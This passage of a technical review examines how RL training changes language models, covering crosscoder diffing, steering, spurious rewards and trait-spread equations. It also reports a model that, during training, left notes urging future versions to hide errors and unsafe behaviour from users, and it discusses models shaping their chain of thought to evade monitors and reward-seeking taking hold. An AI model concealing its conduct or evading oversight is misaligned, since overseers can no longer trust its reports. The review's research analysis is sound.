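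These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. On the selected questions, the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at zero, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and several of the reported improvements are close to that or below it. The study doesn't report a comparison with randomly chosen features or how many questions the base model stopped getting right.

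Some of the improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA before RL, about what guessing among the five options would give, and 50.5% after. Qwen2.5-7B went from 77.6% to 76.1%. The smaller model may just have learned to handle the questions.

### Features that only look new, and changes that disappear

Shi and colleagues keep the feature list short with a penalty on each feature's strength multiplied by the lengths of its directions. This kind of penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a feature has strength f and should have length c in one of the models. If the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus a penalty with weight β, it chooses the length

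$$d = \max\left(0,\; c - \frac{\beta}{2f}\right)$$

Suppose a feature's correct lengths are 0.3 before RL and 0.5 after, and the penalty reduces each by 0.3. The crosscoder then learns lengths of 0 and 0.2, so r, the after-RL length divided by the sum of both, is 1 instead of about 0.63. The feature looks as if RL created it, when RL only strengthened it. This example treats f as fixed and ignores other features.

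Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues warn of this shrinkage in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), along with a related fault called latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one concept with different features in the two models. To avoid both, they use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens and needs no penalty on length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) also uses BatchTopK.

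Crosscoders can also miss real changes. A feature that rarely fires contributes little to the total error, so the crosscoder spends its limited places on common features that both models share. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for differences between the models and adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| (x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}) - (W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}})\, z_\Delta \right\|^2$$

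Here z_Δ contains only the strengths of the reserved features, so the shared features can't account for the difference. Kassem and colleagues also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers. This provides the crosscoder with text on which the two models are likely to differ.

Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. It found a feature that controlled the quirk in all ten models. An earlier design found such a feature in six of the ten, and two plain BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five. When the two models being compared were identical, r stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for the reserved features, so the method did not produce false differences. But the tests covered narrow fine-tuning of models with up to 9 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether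 the corrections would change the results for long RL runs on reasoning.

### A tool-use skill that leaks through the crosscoder

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained with RL to call software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders on the pair, most of which had some features reserved for each model. They then replaced each model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them and let the model continue writing.

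Replacing the base model's activations in this way, without any fine-tuning, raised the share of 100 test prompts in which it named a suitable tool from zero to 6.8%, averaged over the 48 crosscoders. The model never produced a tool call in the required format.

The experiment doesn't show that the base model could already choose tools. The crosscoder had learned from the RL model's activations, and half of its training samples were tool-use examples, so the crosscoder's copies of activations could themselves push the base model towards tool use. The RL model's score rose from 19% to 50% when these copies replaced its activations, which shows that they changed behaviour instead of just reproducing it. Shportko and colleagues treat the 6.8 points as a leak, and suggest that anyone who releases such a crosscoder might accidentally pass on the stronger model's abilities.

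The researchers got their largest effect by steering the RL model rather than the base model. Strengthening one feature, which responds to the markers around tool calls, raised the RL model's score by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. In the example they print, the unsteered RL model replies that the user's request is unclear and asks for details. With the feature strengthened, it makes up a request to split a list into chunks of two and calls the right tool for it, which the grader counts as a success. The feature controls how readily the model calls a tool, which is different from the ability to recognize when a tool is useful. The researchers likewise say they measured a tendency rather than a missing ability.

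### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff and colleagues make the most direct argument that RL teaches a model when to use skills it already has. They tried to reproduce the trained model's performance by adding a small number of steering vectors to the base model.

They first trained a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they then trained a vector to add to the base model's activations. The vector made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token where the two models' choices differed. To solve a problem, the program runs both models together. If both choose the same next token, the program writes it. Otherwise, the program uses the SAE to pick a category from the reasoning model's activations, adds that category's vector to the base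 model's activations, and writes the token the base model then chooses.

Three of the nine pairs they tested start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows their accuracy on MATH500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
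| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four RL models across three mathematics benchmarks. They recovered the most for the small models, and about half of the gap for the two largest on the two sets of competition problems. The average for SFT was 11%, which seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

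The controls show that the vectors matter. In two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model, and choosing the category at random recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches new steps. They acknowledge that the weak SFT results could also mean their method finds poor vectors for those models.

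It is harder to tell how much the RL model contributes by choosing when to steer. The hybrid steers only 5% to 12% of tokens for the RL models, but it needs the entire RL model to choose them. The RL model processes the problem and everything written so far, and it often disagrees with the base model where the base model is about to go wrong. Choosing among 15 categories can convey up to 3.9 bits per steered token, so 50 steered tokens in a 500-token solution could convey about 195 bits, not counting the information in their positions. That is far too little to spell out the solution, but it could be enough to help the base model avoid several mistakes.

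Even if the conclusion is right, it is consistent with both sharpening and expansion, because a reusable rule for when to use familiar steps can itself be a strategy, as in the triangle solution to the square-root problem.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case where a model had the parts of a behaviour before it showed the behaviour. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version often stops and tries another approach. They ran the base model on the distilled model's reasoning and averaged the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. They then subtracted its average activation over all the reasoning to get a direction in activation space.

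When the researchers added this direction to the distilled model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding it to the base model had no such effect. A second direction, computed from the distilled model's own activations, didn't make the base model backtrack either. Its cosine similarity with the first was 0.74, where 1 would mean they were identical. The first direction does not directly raise the probability of the word "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that comes before a change of approach.

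The simplest explanation is that the base model already represented something relevant, and training made later parts of the network respond to it by backtracking. Ward and colleagues studied only one model, which learned from worked solutions rather than rewards, although those solutions came from a model trained with RL. They also found that backtracking and the direction can each occur without the other, so the direction is only part of the mechanism.

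### Does successful steering show that the ability was already there?

A small push that makes the starting model perform like the trained one is evidence of elicitation only if the push doesn't supply the ability. Fixed-SAE Track chose its directions based on which features RL had strengthened. In the hybrids, the vectors were trained to imitate the RL model's tokens.

One of the test models for Delta-Crosscoder shows why this matters. Researchers had fine-tuned it to believe that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The starting model rejected the claim, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the direction they had found in the pair. It is hard to describe this as bringing out a belief that the starting model already held. The direction seems to have carried at least part of what fine-tuning had added. (The question did mention the temperature, so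 the direction may have supplied only a tendency to agree.)

A steering vector is small, but it has enough capacity to encode a strategy. A vector of 1,536 16-bit numbers can hold 24,576 bits, while a macro in the 20-letter grammar of Abdulsalam and colleagues takes only about 17 bits to specify. Nobody has shown that steering vectors carry strategies in this way.

Similar scores also don't show that two models compute their answers the same way. In the format experiment, the steered model got 23 of 120 problems right and the RL model got 21. Du and colleagues don't report how many problems both models solved, so the two sets might be mostly the same or quite different. Even on a problem both solved, one model could have used calculus while the other reasoned about triangles.

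Du and colleagues provide better evidence for elicitation, which uses nothing taken from the RL model. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after RL. Without RL, the model solved each of them within 64 attempts. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt also raised the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after RL. On MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL.

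For grade-school problems, elicitation explains nearly all of the gain from RL, and sampling and prompting provide stronger evidence for this than steering does. But none of the five feature-level studies examined a task where RL had clearly enabled a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts, so they mostly looked for new features where there was little reason to expect any.

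### The same features in a different order

A sparse autoencoder takes as input the activations of one token, or the average over one sentence, while a strategy can extend over thousands of tokens. Suppose two rollouts contain the same 100 sentences, but in one the model checks an intermediate result before building on it, and in the other it checks the result at the end. If each sentence activates the same features equally strongly in both rollouts, each feature's average strength is also the same. With 15 categories of sentence, there are more than 10¹¹⁷ possible sequences of 100 sentences, and these averages don't distinguish sequences that differ only in order.

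Venhoff and colleagues built their hybrids partly because, they argue, a rule for coordinating several kinds of step across a whole solution is hard to break down into individual directions. The arithmetic features in Fixed-SAE Track are a small example. They existed before RL, but they faded over the course of a solution in the starting model and stayed active in the RL model.

Training can also change how the rest of the network uses a feature without changing the feature itself. Model diffing would probably classify the backtracking direction in Llama as shared, although only the distilled model backtracks in response to it. The same could happen with a macro in the grammar. A model that learns to turn "bae" into "a" in one step already has features for all three letters. It has to learn a new connection between them, which need not create any new features.

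## Why the path from reward to strategy is hard to trace

Comparing a model's features before and after RL can show what changed, but not why training produced that change rather than another. Suppose a trained model solves the square-root problem with triangles. Removing features one at a time might show which parts of the network the triangle method depends on. To explain why the model came to use triangles, researchers would also need to know what earlier versions of the policy sampled, which rollouts earned rewards, and what would have happened with different samples.

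### Credit for a useless step

In the example of one training step, two of eight rollouts reach the right answer, and every token in those two gets an advantage of +1.73. Suppose both also work out the average of the numbers a₁ to aₙ, which is 17/n, and never use it. The tokens of this useless calculation get the same +1.73 as the tokens that set up the triangles. If one of the six failed rollouts also contains the calculation, the calculation's advantages across the three rollouts add up to about +2.9, so GRPO still makes it more likely.

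Over many groups, training pushes a step unrelated to success down as often as up, but the individual pushes are large. If every rollout has a 30% chance of including the step, whatever the rollout's outcome, the summed advantages of the rollouts that include it have a standard deviation of about 1.3 in each group of eight that contains both successes and failures. Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the step back towards its original frequency after a run of upward pushes that happened by chance.

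If the trained model always calculates the average, a researcher can test whether this helps by stopping rollouts just before that step and sampling continuations with and without it. Detecting an improvement in success rate from 50% to 60% for a single step would take about 400 continuations of each kind. Even a clear result would apply only to the finished model. The habit may have prevented mistakes early in training, when the policy was weaker, and persisted after it stopped being useful.

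### A model that writes its own training data

In supervised training, the examples exist before the run begins, so a researcher could in principle retrain without one of them to see how it affected the model. In RL, the model generates its training data during the run. Removing one rollout from step 50 of R1-Zero's run would slightly change the weights at step 51. The policy would then sample different text, and any of the 5.3 million later rollouts could change. The effect of that one rollout therefore includes its influence on all the later data.

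A complete log of the run would therefore be useful but not enough. It would show what the model wrote and the reward each rollout received, but not where a different sequence of samples would have led. In Geodesic's simulations, identical starting policies came to favour different strategies because of the samples drawn in the first few steps. If this happens in real runs, a model may favour a strategy partly because that strategy happened to appear in an early batch.

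The log also contains no evidence about strategies the policy never tried. A strategy may be missing from the trained model because it earned less reward than the alternatives or because no rollout contained it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an online essay, makes the same point about motivations, by which it means high-level features that influence a model's behaviour, not felt desires. Exploration determines which motivations the reward evaluates.

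Even the strategies that the policy does try can earn identical rewards. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts a model's patterns of reasoning from how far each pattern leads to behaviour that gets it reinforced and how likely the pattern was beforehand. A programming model might pass its tests by working out what the user needs or by working out what the tests check. If both approaches pass every test, the rewards give no evidence of which one the model learned. The difference would show only on tasks where the two approaches lead to different programs.

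### Large gains from random rewards

The most direct test of whether a gain came from the reward is to replace the reward with one that contains no useful information. Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. (Rulin Shao is not the Shao of the DeepSeekMath paper.) The table shows how much accuracy on MATH-500 rose under each kind of reward they tried.

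| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer used as the label | 24.1 |
| Nothing, because rewards were random | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards achieved almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers, even though they carried no information about which answers were right. Someone who had run only the experiment that rewarded correct answers would probably have credited those rewards with the whole gain. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models, so their effect must depend on the starting model.

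Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one step can move a token's probability. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages should cancel on average, but clipping upsets this balance. If the limit is 20% in either direction, the bounds for a token with a probability of 0.9 are 0.72 and 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so for this token clipping can limit a decrease but never an increase. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the bounds are 0.016 and 0.024, and clipping can limit movement either way. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

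In Qwen2.5-Math models, one such habit is "code reasoning", where the model writes a program as part of its solution without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. This switch probably doesn't explain the entire 21.4-point gain in accuracy. The share rose by 25 to 35 points, so for the switch alone to produce that gain, code solutions would have to be 61 to 86 points more accurate than the others on the questions where the model switched.

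### Disagreement about the cause

Other researchers think the model had memorised the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 from the first 60% of each one, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

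This is strong evidence that the model had seen the problems, but it doesn't explain why a model that had memorised the answers scored so poorly before RL. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gain to training that activates shortcuts to memorised answers. On this account, random rewards elicit recall, which would not help on a new problem.

A third explanation is that the starting model was already strong. *Checking the Checkers* cites work finding that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. A more predictable policy can score much higher without learning anything about the answers. Karan and Du raised the same model's MATH500 score from 49.6% to 69.0% just by lowering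 the temperature, a gain nearly as large as the one from random rewards.

The size of the gain is in doubt. If formatting errors lower a model's starting score, the gain looks larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and they question whether the papers measured those scores properly. They argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt.

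The results of training depend on the input as well as the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on meaningless sequences of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve the maths problem. The two trained versions had very different accuracy, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In another test, two versions of a model received identical rollouts and random rewards, but one changed more than the other. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour by itself, and some random updates then happen to reinforce it.

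*Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could make the policy more predictable, which could make it recall memorised answers more often.

The dispute also affects the evidence about sharpening, much of which comes from Qwen models tested on MATH500. A base model's eventual success on a problem it has memorised is weak evidence about which strategies it can reach. Memorisation is less of a concern for results on AIME 2025.

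### When the pretraining data are known

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided some of this uncertainty by pretraining models on public data they chose themselves. Besides mathematical documents, they used up to three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM contains 12.3 million problems that GPT-3.5 solved in code. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions in a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million in ordinary language. The researchers then applied RL on GSM8K problems, rewarding only correct answers, and counted how many responses followed each format.

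In every mixture tested, the model converged on one format and nearly stopped using the others. A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three datasets, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass over the RL problems. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end, and a stronger KL penalty prevented the fall by keeping some solutions in ordinary language.

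Because the researchers knew the pretraining data, they could trace the format that became dominant to a particular dataset, but they couldn't give a simple rule for why it prevailed. One 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its responses in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and it converged on TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model started with a similar split and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format and ended up less accurate. The most accurate format prevailed in most runs, but neither it nor the most common format always did.

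Model size also changed the outcome. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same three datasets, came to favour ordinary language, although that had been its least common format. A developer who had studied only the small model would have predicted the wrong result for the larger one.

RL also strengthened details that could hardly have affected the answers. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its programs, but settled on one style during RL. A likely reason is that the preferred mark appeared more often in correct programs, so RL reinforced it along with them, as it did the useless calculation in the square-root example.

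*Echo Chamber* is good evidence that RL can make one pretraining format dominant. It shows more about where a solution's style came from than about where its reasoning came from, because two programs in the same format can use different methods, and the same method can appear in code or in ordinary language.

### The written reasoning as a record

A model's chain of thought can reveal a lot about its strategies. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Such text reveals a tendency that a score wouldn't show, but it doesn't show which rewards made the tendency more common.

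The text can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In code reasoning, a response may look like a program's execution log even though no program ran, so the model must have produced the result some other way. Wen and colleagues found that many correct answers late in a DAPO training run came with flawed reasoning. Either the errors cancelled out or the model reached the answer by a route it didn't write down.

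RL itself can remove steps from a model's written solutions. In the grammar experiment, the trained model turned "bae" directly into "a". Someone reading only its solutions would have seen a correct step but not the two rules behind it.

Larger models may leave more of their reasoning out of the chain of thought. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, covers a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, to OpenAI's concerns about whether observers can still monitor models through their reasoning. Kaplan accepted that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out. He also said that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked to. Both changes make the chain of thought weaker evidence about a model's strategy, though Kaplan expects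 it to remain useful for catching particular kinds of misconduct.

Researchers can change an intermediate number in a model's written reasoning and see whether the final answer changes to match. If it does, the model was probably using that number. If the answer stays the same, the model may have computed it elsewhere or corrected the error. This tests how the trained model uses its text, but doesn't show which samples and rewards in training led it to write that text.

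### Missing records and costly repeats

Many of these questions would be easier to answer with frequent checkpoints, all the rollouts and several repeats of the training run. Outsiders rarely have even the starting checkpoint of a frontier model. Repeats are expensive for everyone, and a few of them give only a rough estimate of how often runs learn a strategy. If a strategy appears in three of five runs with different random seeds, the true share of runs that would learn it could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

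The numbers that companies publish narrow down the cause only a little. According to IT之家, Kaplan released the pretraining losses of successive Claude models and compared them with Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of around 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5.

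Kaplan uses these figures to argue that large-scale RL can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. The figures are good evidence that something after pretraining mattered. But a developer can also change the supervised examples or the length of the responses between releases, and we can't tell from a single index which strategies improved.

One planned project would give outside researchers much better records. UA.News reports that six specialists from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, will work inside OpenAI. They are to receive relevant code and datasets, the results of RL runs, including rewards and any available reasoning, and permission to query intermediate checkpoints. They will study, among other things, whether training creates incentives to undermine safety controls. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and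 OpenAI can limit how much evidence Apollo publishes. Within those limits, the researchers could use intermediate checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared, and rollouts from just before then to find what reward it was receiving.

### Explaining the change itself

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should explain the change between two checkpoints itself. They give the example of a medical model that recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies before a modification and 20% afterwards. Examining only the later model might show that it attends to words such as "mild" and "wait", but not whether the earlier model did the same.

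One proposed method would take three inputs: the model before the change, the model after it, and the intervention in between. The proposal lists ten requirements. For example, the method's findings should hold up when prompts are paraphrased, it should use intermediate checkpoints to find when the change began, and it should make claims that further experiments could prove wrong.

The most useful requirement for studying RL's effects is a placebo control, which separates the effect of an intervention from the drift that any training causes. A run with random rewards is a natural placebo. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such a run would have shown that 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained did not depend on correct rewards. Comparing features before and after an ordinary run cannot distinguish features that needed correct rewards from those that random rewards would also have strengthened.

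Ciaperoni and colleagues offer standards and some illustrative experiments, but not a finished method. Meeting all the standards would help explain a past change much better, but it wouldn't by itself predict the next one.

Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, takes a narrower approach, dividing a search agent's improvement among four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. Selvendran assigned each role to either the trained or the untrained model, so that both could work on the same attempt, and tested all 16 combinations.

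*CO-GRAFT* divides the credit using Shapley values, which average a role's contribution over every order in which the trained model could take over the roles. Suppose there were only two roles, reasoning and answer extraction. The untrained agent scores 30. The score rises to 40 if the trained model takes over only reasoning, 45 if it takes over only answer extraction, and 62 if it takes over both. Reasoning adds 10 points if it comes first and 17 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 13.5. Answer extraction gets the other 18.5 of the 32 points gained.

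Across agents based on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, reasoning accounted for less of the gain and answer extraction for more. This fits Zhai and colleagues' suggestion that RL changed how their agent used the retrieved passages more than how it searched. Two agents with equal gains in total score may have improved at different things, so the total can be misleading. *CO-GRAFT* shows which of the agent's roles improved, but not why the rewards improved them.

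### Traits the reward does not target

A different line of work tracks one measurable trait through training and asks what made it spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a response's score for some trait, such as 1 if it restates the question and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's average level T is then

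$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

This is the Price equation. The selection term is positive when the responses that gained probability tend to have the trait. The transmission term covers changes in the same response's score between checkpoints. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as whether a response restates the question, because the same text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it.

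For example, suppose 20% of rollouts are correct and restate the question, 10% are correct and don't, 20% are wrong and restate it, and 50% are wrong and don't. An update makes every correct rollout 1.5 times as likely and scales down all the wrong ones by the same factor, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Restating the question rises from 40% of rollouts to 45.7%, although the reward doesn't depend on it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

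The researchers tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across training conditions. They measured how far an incorrect hint swayed the model's choice before and after training. When at least half the training hints had been correct, the trained model followed almost every incorrect one. The sum of the selection terms closely matched the measured change.

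For a trait of the text, the equation is true by definition, so the match mainly confirms that samples can estimate its terms well, rather than testing the theory. Calculating ω also requires the checkpoint after the update, so the equation can account for a change only after it has occurred.

A covariance also does not show whether the trait helped to earn the reward. Restating the question might do nothing, while copying a hint that is right half the time would help a model that would otherwise guess among four options. Both would appear as positive selection. To tell them apart, a researcher would still have to add or remove the trait and see whether success changes.

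Traits inside the network are also hard to track because training can change what a direction in the activations represents. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. An ordinary RL run trains every layer, so a feature could seem to become more common only because what it represents has changed.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition to address which training pressures make a trait more common, a question the Price equation leaves open. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes it as a formal framework for measuring those pressures and reports verifying it across different RL pipelines. According to Apollo Research, these measurements would help researchers compare and test the qualitative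 arguments that now dominate discussion of why trait rates change.

Separating the pressures would be more useful than knowing only their total. A developer who knew that one group of tasks was causing a misaligned trait to spread could change those tasks and check whether the trait stopped spreading. That check would also test the explanation, which matching the total cannot do. Someone would still need to have named the trait and found a way to measure it.

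### From accounting to forecasting

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict changes before RL begins. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the starting model's rollouts, and those rollouts have an average advantage of Ā, the behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour in 2% of rollouts with an average advantage of 1 gets the same push as one in 20% with an average advantage of 0.1. Across 318 training runs, the report compares the gains this approach predicts from the SFT checkpoint with the gains that RL produced. Using prevalence and advantage together worked better than using prevalence alone.

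Unlike the Price equation, this method makes predictions that could turn out wrong, and *Echo Chamber* suggests where they might. It compares two models trained on different amounts of OpenMathInstruct1. The formats' starting shares were similar across the two models, and TinyGSM solutions were more accurate in both, but the models converged on different formats. A forecast based only on prevalence and reward would have trouble predicting that difference.

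The missing factor may be how quickly each approach improves with practice, which *Physics of RL*, an online post about a mathematical toy model, calls learnability. The post examines when RL produces a reward-seeker, a model that habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and then acts on that reasoning. In the toy model, every rollout either contains such reasoning or relies on task-specific skills. Each approach has its own success rate, which rises faster the more often the model uses that approach. Reward-seeking can become dominant because it works better at the start or because it improves faster. It can also fail to, despite an early advantage, if the task-specific skills catch up before it has spread.

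Practice on one task can also carry over to others. Suppose that training on one task strengthens reward-seeking there, and strengthens it a tenth as much on every other task. With 100 similar tasks, the habit grows 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as with one task, while a skill that doesn't carry over gains nothing from the other 99. The post therefore predicts that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking works better on average than the ordinary skills and carries over at least as well. In the post's simulations, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become dominant. Plotted against the habit's starting frequency, with both on logarithmic scales, the variety needed is close to a straight line.

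So far this prediction rests only on equations. The model assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not strengthen the reward-seeking approach, which the post describes as unrealistic. One commenter objected that the model also ignores how hard a skill is to learn. If that were included, a general habit that replaced many separate skills might spread more easily than the model predicts, while one that depended on those skills might not spread at all.

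According to the post, testing the toy model on existing RL runs is hopeless because nobody could check its assumptions one at a time. The post proposes small language-model experiments in which researchers set the starting frequency of reward-seeking and measure how well each approach works, how fast it improves and how far it carries over. They would then train on progressively larger sets of tasks to test the toy model's prediction that reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting frequency as the set grows.
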